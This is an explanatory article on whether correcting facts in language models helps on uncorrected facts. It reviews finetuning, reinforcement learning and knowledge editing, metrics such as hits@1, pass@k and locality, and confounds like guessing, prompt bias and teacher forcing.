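# Whether correcting some facts in a language model improves its answers on facts it was not corrected on

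## What is being corrected, and what counts as an unseen fact?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots run on such models, and some of their answers to factual questions are wrong. Developers can correct a wrong answer in a finished model, but any correction covers a limited list of facts, and users will ask about others. Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about whether correcting the listed facts improves answers about facts not on the list, partly because they mean different things by a fact that the correction left out.

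### How a model comes to answer factual questions

Facts get into a model as a by-product of prediction. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and keep adjusting its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine what it computes, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such single steps:

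$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The formula has no term for truth. Still, a network that must predict the last word of "The capital of France is Paris" will do better if its weights associate Paris with France and with capitals. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) report in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* that this association builds up in small steps. Each time the training text states a fact, the probability of the right continuation rises a little, then falls part of the way back while the network trains on other things. Facts that appear frequently in the text survive this decline, but rare ones may not.

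Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canada, capital, Ottawa). To test a model on a triple, Petroni and colleagues use a template for the relation to produce a sentence with the object missing, such as "The capital of Canada is ...". They count the model as knowing the fact if it fills the gap correctly. They call the resulting score a lower bound, since a different template might have drawn out a correct answer that theirs missed. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) takes its facts from Wikipedia articles and treats them as propositions about two entities, because facts in ordinary prose often involve several relations at once and a triple records only one.

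Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between positions in the text and feed-forward layers that transform the information at each position. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual account of how these models recall a triple. In this account, early attention layers gather the tokens of a name at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers then work like a lookup table, with the name as the key and associated information as the value. A late attention layer selects the information that the relation calls for and moves it to the position where the answer is due. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located the lookup in the middle feed-forward layers and reasoned that if a fact was stored there, it could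 be rewritten there. Their running example is an edit that moves Seattle's Space Needle to Paris. The lookup table is only an analogy, because no row of the network is reserved for Canada, and the matrix that holds one association also holds many others.

Canada's capital shows how the process can go wrong. Toronto is bigger than Ottawa and more often in the news, so a body of text may well put "Toronto" near "Canada" more often than "Ottawa". Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, illustrate this with invented counts, 246 appearances together for Toronto and 19 for Ottawa. A model that goes mainly by which words keep company will answer Toronto. Kang and Choi call this co-occurrence bias: preferring a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer. (They also measured it in real models, with facts a good deal more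 obscure than this one. A current chatbot will hardly miss Ottawa.)

Next-token training naturally produces this bias toward co-occurrence. As Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) point out in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, the training objective rewards any pattern that helps predict the next word, and it is easier to learn which words appear together than how two things are related. To tell which of these a model has learned, they propose comparing the probability of "Paris" after "The capital city of France is" with its probability after "The capital city of France is not". The second probability should be much lower if the model has learned the relation, but only slightly different if it has learned just the co-occurrence.

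### Three ways to correct a model

Supervised finetuning is the most direct of the three methods. Developers train the pretrained model further on a small set of sentences or questions with their right answers, so that "Ottawa" becomes more probable after "The capital of Canada is". The training works like pretraining on a much smaller scale and can change every weight in the network, although versions that need less compute train only a small set of added weights. The effect to expect on other facts depends on which facts are in the training set. Kang and Choi suggest debiased finetuning, which leaves out the facts whose subject and object appear together most often. For the remaining facts, co-occurrence is a poor guide to the right answer. Training on them is meant to make the model rely less on co-occurrence in general, including for facts outside the training set.

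Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers. The model answers each question several times, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model as the grader, so that a correct answer in unexpected words is still marked right. Training then adjusts the probability of each answer according to how its mark compares with the others in its group. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of Canada and answers Toronto seven times and Ottawa once. Training makes Ottawa more probable and Toronto less so. If all eight answers are Toronto, the model learns nothing from that round, because it is never shown the right answer and has to produce it itself. Users of the method therefore hope that it will help the model recall whatever its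 weights already hold more reliably, and not only repair the facts it was trained on. Yang and colleagues forbid any written reasoning before the answer to isolate plain recall, whereas *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to models that reason their way to a remembered fact.

Knowledge editing aims to change a single fact, such as replacing (Canada, capital, Toronto) with (Canada, capital, Ottawa), while disturbing as little else as possible and avoiding the computation that retraining requires. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, sort the main methods into three families. Some are restrained forms of finetuning. Others, such as MEND, train a second network to work out the weight changes. Locate-then-edit methods, the best known being ROME and its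 successor MEMIT, identify the layers thought to hold the fact and calculate new weights for them. An edit can overwrite an association the model already has or add one it lacks. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the first modification and the second injection.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes editing in practice as changing a model's output for one prompt from an undesired answer to a desired one. People who use editing also want the model to take in the new fact as a careful person would, revising whatever depended on the old fact and leaving the rest alone.

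### Reworded, implied and independent facts

A correction might change a model so that it completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa" instead of "Toronto".

The next question for the model is "Which city serves as Canada's seat of government?" This tests a *reworded fact*, which is the triple just corrected, put in words that the correction did not use. The model may still fail, because rephrasing a question can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same, as Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) note in *Give Me the Facts!*, their survey of such tests. A correction that fails on rewordings has changed little more than the model's response to one sentence. Zucchet and colleagues make the same distinction between knowing that Paris is France's capital and having memorised the sentence that says so.

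If Canada's capital is Ottawa, then it stands on the Ottawa River. This is an *implied fact*, one that must change or become true if the correction is true. To name the river, the model has to combine the corrected triple with a second one, about Ottawa and its river, which the correction didn't mention and the model must already know. A model that still treats Toronto as the capital might name the Don. Some implied facts need no second triple. Answering "Ottawa is the capital of which country?" only requires reversing the correction, and answering "Is Toronto the capital of Canada?" only requires rejecting the old answer. Cohen and colleagues call all the changes that an edit should cause its ripple effect.

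Suppose a model is corrected to say that Canada's capital is Ottawa, not Toronto, and is then asked for the capital of Australia. The answer is Canberra, but the model might say Sydney for much the same reason that it said Toronto. Australia's capital is an *independent fact*, one that cannot be inferred from anything in the correction. If correcting Canada nevertheless helps with Australia, the help must come through something that the two questions share inside the model, such as a general tendency to name the famous city.

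Users of the different methods want opposite things from independent facts. Someone who finetunes or uses reinforcement learning wants the model's answer for Australia's capital to change from Sydney to Canberra even though that fact was not corrected. Someone who uses model editing wants locality, which *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) defines as keeping the model's original behaviour, which includes its mistakes, on queries unrelated to the edit. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) generally need no correct answers for their unrelated questions, because they only train their editor to preserve the unedited model's answers. Read strictly, locality therefore counts an edited model's switch from Sydney to Canberra as a failure.

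Researchers use "generalisation" to mean different things, so one paper can report that corrections generalise and another that they do not, and both can be right. Mitchell and colleagues define an edit's "scope" as the set of questions whose true answer it affects, which includes both rewordings and logical consequences. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* reserves "generalization" for rewordings and calls success on consequences "portability". For Ye and colleagues, generalisation means applying the new fact in unseen complex tasks, especially multi-step questions. Yang and colleagues, who removed every test question that shared a fact with the training set, write about generalising to independent facts.

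The boundaries between the three kinds are also not perfectly sharp. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that an animal is a vertebrate after believing it was an invertebrate. This should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. Even in the Australian example, someone surprised to learn that Canada's capital is not its largest city might reasonably become a little less sure that Sydney is Australia's capital. That would not tell them the answer is Canberra, so the fact counts as independent here, but their doubt might help them on a test that offered only two cities to choose from.

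### Absent facts and facts the model stores but does not produce

When a model names Toronto as Canada's capital, its weights may not encode the fact that the capital is Ottawa, or they may encode it but the model still produces Toronto. Calderon and colleagues call the first case an empty shelf and the second a lost key. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the prospects for transfer to independent facts differ greatly. If the fact is missing, finetuning the model on the capitals of other countries cannot supply it, although it may improve the model's guesses. If the fact is in the weights, a general change in how the model retrieves facts might be enough to bring it out.

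Researchers cannot read a fact directly off a model's weights, so they use indirect tests. Calderon and colleagues test only the model's behaviour. They show the model the Wikipedia passage that contains a fact, cut off just before the answer, and have it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses are right on at least one of these two tasks. It counts as known only if the model also gets more than half right on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two of these are differently worded questions that ask for the object, and the other two are differently worded questions that ask for the subject. A fact is a recall failure if the model encodes it but does not know it, even when allowed to reason before answering. The encoding test does not allow reasoning, because the model might then infer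 a fact that it had never stored.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, look inside the model as well. They collect many candidate answers to a question, pair each correct one with each incorrect one, and define knowledge relative to some method of scoring answers:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Say the candidates are Ottawa, Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver. If the model's output probabilities put only Toronto above Ottawa, then Ottawa scores higher in two of its three pairs, and the external K is 2/3. A small classifier that reads the network's intermediate computations may rank Ottawa first, which would make the internal K equal to 1. Gekhman and colleagues call it hidden knowledge when an internal score like this beats every external one by a clear margin over a whole set of facts.

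A test that takes fewer resources is to supply the first token of the right answer and let the model continue, as Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. This hint may work much as a first sound can help a person recall a word. They caution that the hint carries information, so a correct completion does not show that the fact was stored. For example, a model given "Ott" can pick Ottawa from among Canadian cities while knowing little about capitals.

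Yang and colleagues instead ask the model the same question 128 times, with some randomness in the choice of each token, and call the share of correct answers the fact's *accessibility*. They present it as a practical proxy for how readily the model produces a fact, not as proof that the fact is stored or absent. The measure could mislead in either direction. An answer that never appears in 128 attempts might appear in the next thousand, and a model that had not stored Canada's capital would still sometimes answer Ottawa if it guessed among well-known Canadian cities. Gekhman and colleagues guard against lucky guesses by testing relations such as a person's spouse or a song's record label, which have too many possible answers for guessing to succeed often.

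## How is transfer to unseen facts measured, and what can inflate the score?

Lucky guesses can also inflate scores on facts outside the training set. Finetuning can teach a model to guess better, which raises its score on these facts even if it recalls no more of them than before. How much of a reported gain could come from guessing depends on how the researchers scored the answers and chose the test questions.

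### Scores for held-out facts

Researchers who finetune a model, or train it by reinforcement learning, usually set some facts aside and compare the model's answers on those facts before and after training. The simplest score is *hits@1*, or top-1 accuracy: the share of facts for which the model's top answer is the right one. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, compute it for each relation separately and then average over the relations:

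$$\text{hits@1}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{c_r}{n_r}$$

Here $R$ is the set of relations, $n_r$ is the number of test facts for relation $r$, and $c_r$ is the number of those facts for which the model's top answer is the correct object. Averaging in this order keeps a relation with a thousand facts from outweighing one with fifty.

Hits@1 ignores near misses. If training lifts Ottawa from tenth place to second among the model's answers, hits@1 stays where it was. *Mean reciprocal rank* gives partial credit according to the position of the correct answer:

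$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test facts, and $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the correct answer for fact $i$. Ottawa's contribution would rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

Both scores depend on which answers the model may choose from. Some researchers allow only answers of the right type, such as cities when the question is about a capital, which Youssef and colleagues call typed querying. A shorter list makes the ranking easier and a correct guess more likely. LAMA, a benchmark built by Petroni and colleagues, tests models with hand-written fill-in-the-blank prompts. Zhong and colleagues used these prompts with BERT, an early language model that predicts blanked-out words, and measured 31.1%. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports 37.1% for BERT on the same prompts with typed querying. The shorter list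 probably explains most of the difference.

*Accuracy by frequency bin* is hits@1 again, but for one group of facts at a time:

$$\text{acc}_b=\frac{c_b}{n_b}$$

Test facts are grouped by how often their subject and object appear together in the pretraining text. Group $b$ contains $n_b$ facts, and the model's top answer is right for $c_b$ of them. A correction that weakens co-occurrence bias should help most with rare pairs, but a loss on common pairs could cancel out that improvement in an overall average.

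For *pass@k*, the model answers each question $k$ times with some randomness, and a question counts as solved if at least one answer is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of solving the question is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that gives the right answer 2% of the time has a 92% chance of giving it at least once in 128 attempts. Comparing scores at small and large numbers of attempts ($k$), before and after training, helps to show whether training brought out answers that the model already gave occasionally. But lucky guesses also raise the score a lot at large $k$, since picking at random from fifty cities 128 times gives the same 92% chance.

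These four formulas work on any list of facts, but they measure transfer to independent facts only if the test facts can't be inferred from the training facts.

### Scores for edits

Editing researchers compare the model before the edit, $f$, with the model after it, $f'$. They use four main scores. Each is the share of its test questions that meet the condition in the second column below. The examples assume an edit that changes the model's answer for Canada's capital from Toronto to Ottawa.

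| Score | Condition for success | Example | Kind of fact tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy, or reliability | $f'(q)=o^*$, where $q$ is the question used in the edit and $o^*$ the new answer | "The capital of Canada is" gives Ottawa | The corrected fact itself |
| Paraphrase accuracy | $f'(q')=o^*$, where $q'$ rewords $q$ | "Which city serves as Canada's seat of government?" gives Ottawa | Reworded |
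| Portability | $f'(q_c)=o_c$, where $o_c$ follows from the edit | "On which river does Canada's capital stand?" gives the Ottawa River | Implied |
| Locality | $f'(q_u)=f(q_u)$, where the edit has no bearing on $q_u$ | "What is the capital of Australia?" gives the same answer as before, even if that was Sydney | Independent |

Efficacy tests no unseen fact at all, so an efficacy of 100% is compatible with no transfer of any kind.

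Some papers count rewordings of an edited fact and consequences of it under one name. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls both "generality", so a method that handled every rewording but no consequences could get a middling score that describes neither result well. Its rule for separating consequences from unrelated facts is more helpful. It turns chains of linked triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into questions. If a chain contains the whole edited triple, the answer should change with the edit. If it contains only part of the triple, or none of it, the answer should stay the same. Suppose an edit makes Ottawa the capital of Canada. "On which river does Canada's capital stand?" needs the whole edited triple, while "On which river does Ottawa stand?" mentions the new capital but doesn't depend on its being the capital.

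Benchmarks also differ in whether they test rewordings of a corrected fact or consequences that take several steps to infer. Of these two, the widely used CounterFact benchmark tests only rewordings and the benchmark of Cohen and colleagues tests only multi-step consequences, according to a comparison by Chen and colleagues.

### Learning and learning to recall

In an invented example, researchers finetune a model on the instruments that some musicians play and then test it on 1,000 other musicians. 400 of them play the piano, and the other 600 are split evenly among 60 other instruments. Before finetuning, the model recalls the instruments of 100 pianists and 150 other musicians and is wrong about the rest, so its hits@1 is 25%.

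Finetuning teaches the model that "piano" is the most likely answer, but nothing about these 1,000 people. The model now answers "piano" whenever it can't recall anything better. This is correct for the 300 pianists it used to get wrong, so Hits@1 rises from 25% to 55%, although the model recalls the same 250 facts as before. A model that answered "piano" for everyone would score 40%, which looks like an improvement over 25%, even though it would get 150 facts wrong that the original model got right.

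Zhong and colleagues showed that something like this happens in practice. Earlier researchers had tried to get more facts out of BERT by tuning its prompts on a set of training facts, none of which appeared in the LAMA test. This tuning was not expected to give away the test answers, since learning that Dante was born in Florence should not reveal where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues also had a method of this kind, OptiPrompt, which leaves BERT's weights unchanged and adjusts a few input vectors that replace the words of the prompt. It raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% with hand-written prompts to 48.6%. Zhong and colleagues then asked whether BERT contained that many more facts than the hand-written prompts had revealed, or whether the tuned prompts had partly learned the answers from the training facts.

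The first check used no language model. A rule that answered every question with the relation's most common training answer scored 17.3% on LAMA. A simple statistical classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%, and it did far better on some relations. It reached 62.0% for manufacturers, because a name like "Chevrolet Impala" contains the maker's name, and 59.6% for memberships, where it apparently learned that subjects with "football" in their names are probably members of FIFA.

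Next they replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and tuned prompts for the randomized network. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of the answers right, against 50.8% with the pretrained BERT on the same slightly reduced version of LAMA. Finetuning the randomized network gave 19.8%, against 51.9% for the pretrained one. The randomized network had no facts from pretraining to recall, so its correct answers must have come from the training facts. Most of these correct answers were the most common answer for the relation.

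AutoPrompt, an older method that searches for actual words to put in the prompt, scored 0% with the scrambled network, but it may still learn to guess. With the real BERT, its prompt for the relation "position held" made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Very small changes to a prompt can have a similar effect. When a prompt-mining method changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", BERT's share of "bishop" answers rose from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

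The real BERT may well recall some facts that it could also have guessed, so subtracting the scrambled network's 19.9% from the real network's 50.8% would not isolate recall. Zhong and colleagues instead split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if the classifier or either of two finetuned control networks got it right. One control network had all its weights scrambled, and the other only its word representations. About 31% of the facts were easy. On these, OptiPrompt scored 75.6% and the hand-written prompts 41.5%. On the hard facts, the scores were 33.0% and 24.3%. Tuning the prompts therefore seems to have improved BERT's recall, but by about 9 points rather than the headline 17.5. Some of those 9 points could still come from guessing, since a better classifier might have predicted some of the hard facts too.

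LAMA's two capital relations are a useful comparison because hardly any answer occurs twice, and the most common training answer is right only 0.2% of the time. On these relations, the best version of OptiPrompt scored 60.7%, lower than the 68.0% for hand-written prompts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that automatic search has trouble finding them. The result also fits the idea that tuned prompts owe much of their advantage to repeated answers.

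These experiments mostly tuned prompts, while the corrections at issue here change the model. *UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods by hiding the subject, leaving prompts like "___ was born in ___". Any correct answer to such a prompt is a guess. The untuned model was right 5.23% of the time, compared with 13.11% after ordinary finetuning and 15.91% after tuning prompt vectors. Finetuning clearly made the model better at guessing, but it isn't clear that the model relied more on guesses when the prompt included the subject. Across facts, the correlation between the right answer's rank with the subject and its rank without it fell from 0.32 to 0.23 after finetuning, but rose to 0.71 after prompt tuning.

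### Correcting for prompt bias

A prompt can favour certain answers even before any tuning. When Xu and colleagues gave BERT the prompt "___ is affiliated with the ___ religion" with no subject, it put about 90% of the probability on "Christian". They call this *prompt bias*. To measure how much it could add to a benchmark score, they answered every question in a relation with the one answer the prompt favoured most. This scored 5.23% on LAMA with the hand-written prompts and 16.47% with OptiPrompt. On WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but a uniform spread of answers, it never scored above 1.72%.

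They then tried to remove the bias. Let $V_{T(x)}$ be the network's final internal vector at the blank for prompt $T$ with subject $x$, and $V_{T(\cdot)}$ the same vector when the subject is missing. The corrected answer comes from the difference between the two:

$$\tilde V_{T(x)}=V_{T(x)}-V_{T(\cdot)}$$

With the subject "Albanians", for instance, BERT's answer changed from "Christian" to "Muslim". The correction changed accuracy (in %) as follows.

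| Model and prompts | LAMA, before and after | WIKI-UNI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, hand-written | 37.1 → 32.4 | 20.0 → 24.2 |
| BERT, OptiPrompt | 49.7 → 34.1 | 23.1 → 25.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights), hand-written | 51.9 → 48.4 | 27.5 → 31.9 |

The scores fell on LAMA, where some answers are very common, and rose on WIKI-UNI, where answers are balanced. OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts on LAMA shrank from 12.6 points to 1.7. This agrees with what Zhong and colleagues had found by a different method.

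The lower LAMA scores could mean that the subtraction damages the model. Xu and colleagues answer that most of the lost points came from questions whose right answer was one the prompt favoured. When they removed the questions whose right answer was among the 32 most favoured, the subtraction raised LAMA scores too, by up to 10.8 points. This result is weaker evidence than the gains on WIKI-UNI. The subtraction pushes the model away from the favoured answers, which can hardly hurt on a test where those answers are never right, whereas on WIKI-UNI they sometimes are.

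Guessing the common answer is sometimes useful. If 40% of the musicians that users ask about play the piano, a model that falls back on "piano" will be right more often. But the extra correct answers are not evidence that the correction improved its recall, and they would disappear with a different mix of questions.

### Safeguards

One way to control for guessing is to finetune a second model on the same number of randomly chosen facts, as Kang and Choi did when they tested debiased finetuning. Both models learn the question format and that "piano" is a likely answer, so those gains cancel when the models are compared. They don't cancel fully if the two training sets contain different shares of pianists. Filtering out subject-answer pairs that often appear together could easily cause this difference, since a common answer is more likely to appear often with its subjects.

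Another safeguard is to remove test questions that ask for a training fact in other words. Youssef and colleagues warn of such overlap as a risk whenever researchers adapt a model before testing it. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues removed it in two stages:

- A program turned every question into a vector that reflects its meaning, and for each test question it picked out up to ten similar training questions (those with a cosine similarity above 0.8).
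- A large language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then judged whether each pair asked for exactly the same fact. If any pair did, the test question was dropped.

This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and 511 of the 11,313 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Leaving them in would have given the model credit for memorising its training answers.

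The rule is deliberately narrow. Two questions count as different facts if they have the same answer but different subjects, or if they ask for different relations of the same subject. A broader rule would make it hard to build a large test set, but under this one, removing duplicates still leaves training and test questions that share an answer such as "piano". The training facts that Zhong and colleagues used also had no overlap with LAMA. Some implied facts can remain as well. For example, a training question about Canada's capital helps with a test question about the river on which that capital stands, even though the two count as different facts.

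Testing on a different dataset guards against gains that come from learning patterns specific to the training set, such as its most common answers or its style of question. Yang and colleagues trained on one question collection, tested on another, and removed duplicates between the two. Accuracy still rose for all pairings except those with SimpleQA, whose questions the models could almost never answer. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, the training questions come only from TriviaQA, while the test questions also come from four other collections. Two of these, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, have questions that require several facts and some reasoning, so a gain there might reflect better reasoning instead of better recall. Changing the dataset also does not remove every shared pattern, because answers such as "the United States" are common in most quizzes.

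Balancing the answer set is the most direct way to address the guessing problem. Suppose the 1,000 musicians in the invented example were replaced by ten players of each of the 61 instruments, and the model recalled a quarter of the facts for each instrument. Its score would still start at 25%. After it learned to fall back on "piano", it would get all the pianists right but still only a quarter of the others, for a score of about 26%. The 30-point gain would shrink to about one point. LAMA-UHN, a subset of LAMA that leaves out questions whose answers are given away by the subject's name, is still unbalanced. Xu and colleagues found that the answers OptiPrompt is biased towards scored 17.55% on it by themselves, slightly more than on the full LAMA.

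### Teacher forcing and free generation

Many answers are longer than one token, and researchers have two quite different ways of scoring them. With *teacher forcing*, they feed the model the question and the correct answer's earlier tokens, and check whether it predicts the next one. For a correct answer $y_1,\dots,y_m$ to a question $q$, the usual score is the share of tokens that the model gets right:

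$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_w\,p(w\mid q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})=y_t\Big]$$

In *free generation*, the model receives only the question, continues from its own earlier tokens, and ends the answer itself. A judge, usually another language model, then compares the model's answer with the correct one.

Suppose an edit is meant to change a researcher's university from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the edit fails. When generating freely, the model would still say "Illinois". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first word wrong, but the evaluator then supplies "Massachusetts" and the model correctly predicts "Institute of Technology". If each word is one token, the failed edit scores 75%.

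Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested an unedited Llama 3 model on 2,000 questions that editing researchers use to test locality. The model's own answers agreed with the benchmark's on only 33% of the questions. Its teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, a difference of only three points, so this score is a poor measure of whether a model knows a fact.

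Their editing experiments include a result that could easily pass for transfer to independent facts. After 2,000 edits with the method MEMIT, token accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 38.5% to 43.4%. To see what had really happened, Liu and colleagues compared the edited model with the original instead of with the benchmark's answers. One of their measures takes the $k$ most probable next tokens after the question, $S_k$, and computes how many are the same for the old weights $\theta$ and the new weights $\theta^*$:

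$$\frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

For $k=1$ the overlap was 43.6%, so the edited model would begin its answer differently on more than half of the unrelated questions. Accuracy most likely rose because the edits taught the model to answer with a bare name, as the benchmark does. The overlap measure can mislead in the opposite direction, because it covers only the start of the answer. If the model used to begin with "The actor was Hugo Weaving" and now begins with "Hugo", this counts as a change although the model names the same person.

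In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of scoring on the edited facts themselves. They collected questions that models had answered wrongly, then used six editing methods to correct the answers one at a time. The edits succeeded about 96% of the time under the scoring that was standard in editing research, but when the edited models had to answer freely, the average for Llama 2 was 38.5%. Scores also fell by 40 points or more on two older benchmarks, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop. Accuracy on reworded questions fell as well, from 77.9% to 35.1% on the new benchmark.

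The two set-ups differ in several ways, and the same paper contains enough controlled comparisons to examine each difference separately. The table gives the success rate (in %) of three methods on Llama 3. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change to the test | Restrained finetuning | ROME | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scoring: bare question, teacher forcing, share of tokens right | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 |
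| Add task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 41.2 |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 3.6 |
| Have a judge model mark the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 0.3 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 0.0 |

GRACE keeps its edits in an add-on that responds to inputs close to the one used in the edit, which is probably why a few lines of instructions ruined its performance. For the other two methods, ending teacher forcing lowered scores by 8 to 14 points. Letting the model end its own answers, instead of cutting each one off at the length of the correct answer, lowered them by about 22.

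The models often wrote strange text after that point. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly answered Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, then repeated the name over and over. This is a failure for someone who wants to use the model but closer to a success for someone testing whether it learned the fact, so free generation can understate how well a correction worked. Other answers went on to contradict themselves, and for those the lower score seems fair for both purposes.

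Free generation can also overstate an improvement if training makes correct answers easier for the judge to recognise. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. Their judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, which is good evidence that the models had not learned to fool it with wrong answers. But of the answers that people accepted, it rejected 11 from before training and only 5 from after. Correct answers therefore rose by 14 points by the judge's count, from 45 to 59, but by 8 points by the human count, from 56 to 64. The six-point difference came from the judge recognising more of the answers that people considered right. The sample is too small to show how much of the gain in the full experiments came from this effect. With Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that agreed best with people, the rise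 in the same sample was 9 points.

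## Does removing frequent word pairs from the finetuning data help with facts left out of it?

When Kang and Choi proposed debiased finetuning, they ran what is still the most direct test of whether it helps with facts outside the training data.

### The original test

They took their facts from LAMA-TREx, a part of the LAMA benchmark with 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters. They kept only facts whose answer was in the vocabulary of every model they tested, and split these into 20,662 for training and 8,856 for testing. Most of the test facts were independent of the training facts, but probably not all. LAMA-TREx has one relation for a country's capital and another for the country that a city is the capital of, and some of its relations are symmetric, such as sharing a border. A random split can therefore put a fact in the training set and its reversal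 in the test set, which would make the transfer look larger than it was.

The models were three sizes of GPT-Neo, from 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion. All four had learned from the Pile, a public collection of 800 GB of text, so Kang and Choi could count how many of its documents contained both a subject and an object. They used these counts to give each fact a bias score, the conditional probability of the object given the subject:

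$$P(o\mid s)\approx\frac{\text{documents that mention both } s \text{ and } o}{\text{documents that mention } s}$$

If 1,000 documents mentioned Canada and 19 of those also mentioned Ottawa, the score would be 0.019. The relation plays no part in it.

The paper measured the bias before trying to correct it. A rule that always chose the object sharing the most documents with the subject got about 60% of the test facts right when limited to the relation's own answers. GPT-J without finetuning did about as well. In 38% of GPT-J's failures, its answer shared more documents with the subject than the correct answer did. For example, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, with which Google shares 5,167 documents and the correct answer, Nokia, shares 1,744. Such cases made up 15% of failures in the second most frequent bin and 95% in the rarest.

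Part of that rise would occur even if the model guessed at random, because when the correct answer hardly ever appears with the subject, many other answers appear with it more often and would count as "biased" errors. The average scores are better evidence of bias. In the rarest bin, the words that GPT-J produced had an average conditional probability of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for the correct answers. Random guessing would be unlikely to pick words that appear so often with the subject.

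Kang and Choi built the debiased training sets by discarding the 10%, 30% or 50% of facts with the highest bias scores. They did this separately for each relation, because filtering all relations together could have removed nearly every fact from a strongly biased one. For the control model, they discarded the same share of facts at random.

On the training facts, the debiased GPT-J scored higher than the control on rare pairs and lower on frequent ones. Discarding more facts greatly lowered accuracy on frequent pairs and raised it only a little on rare ones. On the test facts, the two models scored about the same, regardless of the co-occurrence count.

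The gain on rare training facts is weaker evidence about bias than it might seem. Kang and Choi scored both models on the original training set, which included the facts that the filters had discarded. At a ratio of 50%, the debiased model had trained on all the lower-scoring facts in each relation and none of the higher-scoring ones, while the control had trained on about half of each. Memorisation alone would produce much the same pattern. If the models learned co-occurrence instead of the relation, as Zhang and colleagues would expect, the training supplied the missing co-occurrences only for the facts it covered, which would not help with the others.

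The test could miss a transfer benefit of a point or two, but not a large one, because a bin of 1,000 facts has a standard error of about 1.6 points when accuracy is near 50%. The bigger limitation is that Kang and Choi's debiasing results come only from GPT-J, a model from 2021, with one-word answers and one fixed sentence per relation. They acknowledge the narrow range of models and the reliance on a single kind of probe. They also found the correlation between accuracy and co-occurrence in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using counts from the Pile as a stand-in for those models' unknown training data, but they did not try to debias them. No one seems to have published a repeat of the debiasing experiment on a newer model.

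### What ordinary finetuning taught

The filter made no difference on test facts, but Kang and Choi report that finetuning itself raised accuracy on them substantially. Some of that gain could be better guessing, as Zhong and colleagues demonstrated for BERT using randomised networks. Two of Kang and Choi's results also suggest this. Before finetuning, the models did much better when they could choose only among the relation's own answers. Afterwards this restriction hardly mattered, so the models had probably learned what kind of word each relation takes. Model size also mattered little after finetuning. If finetuning mainly helped the models retrieve stored facts, size would probably have mattered more, because the largest model had nearly fifty times as many weights as the smallest and presumably stored many more facts.

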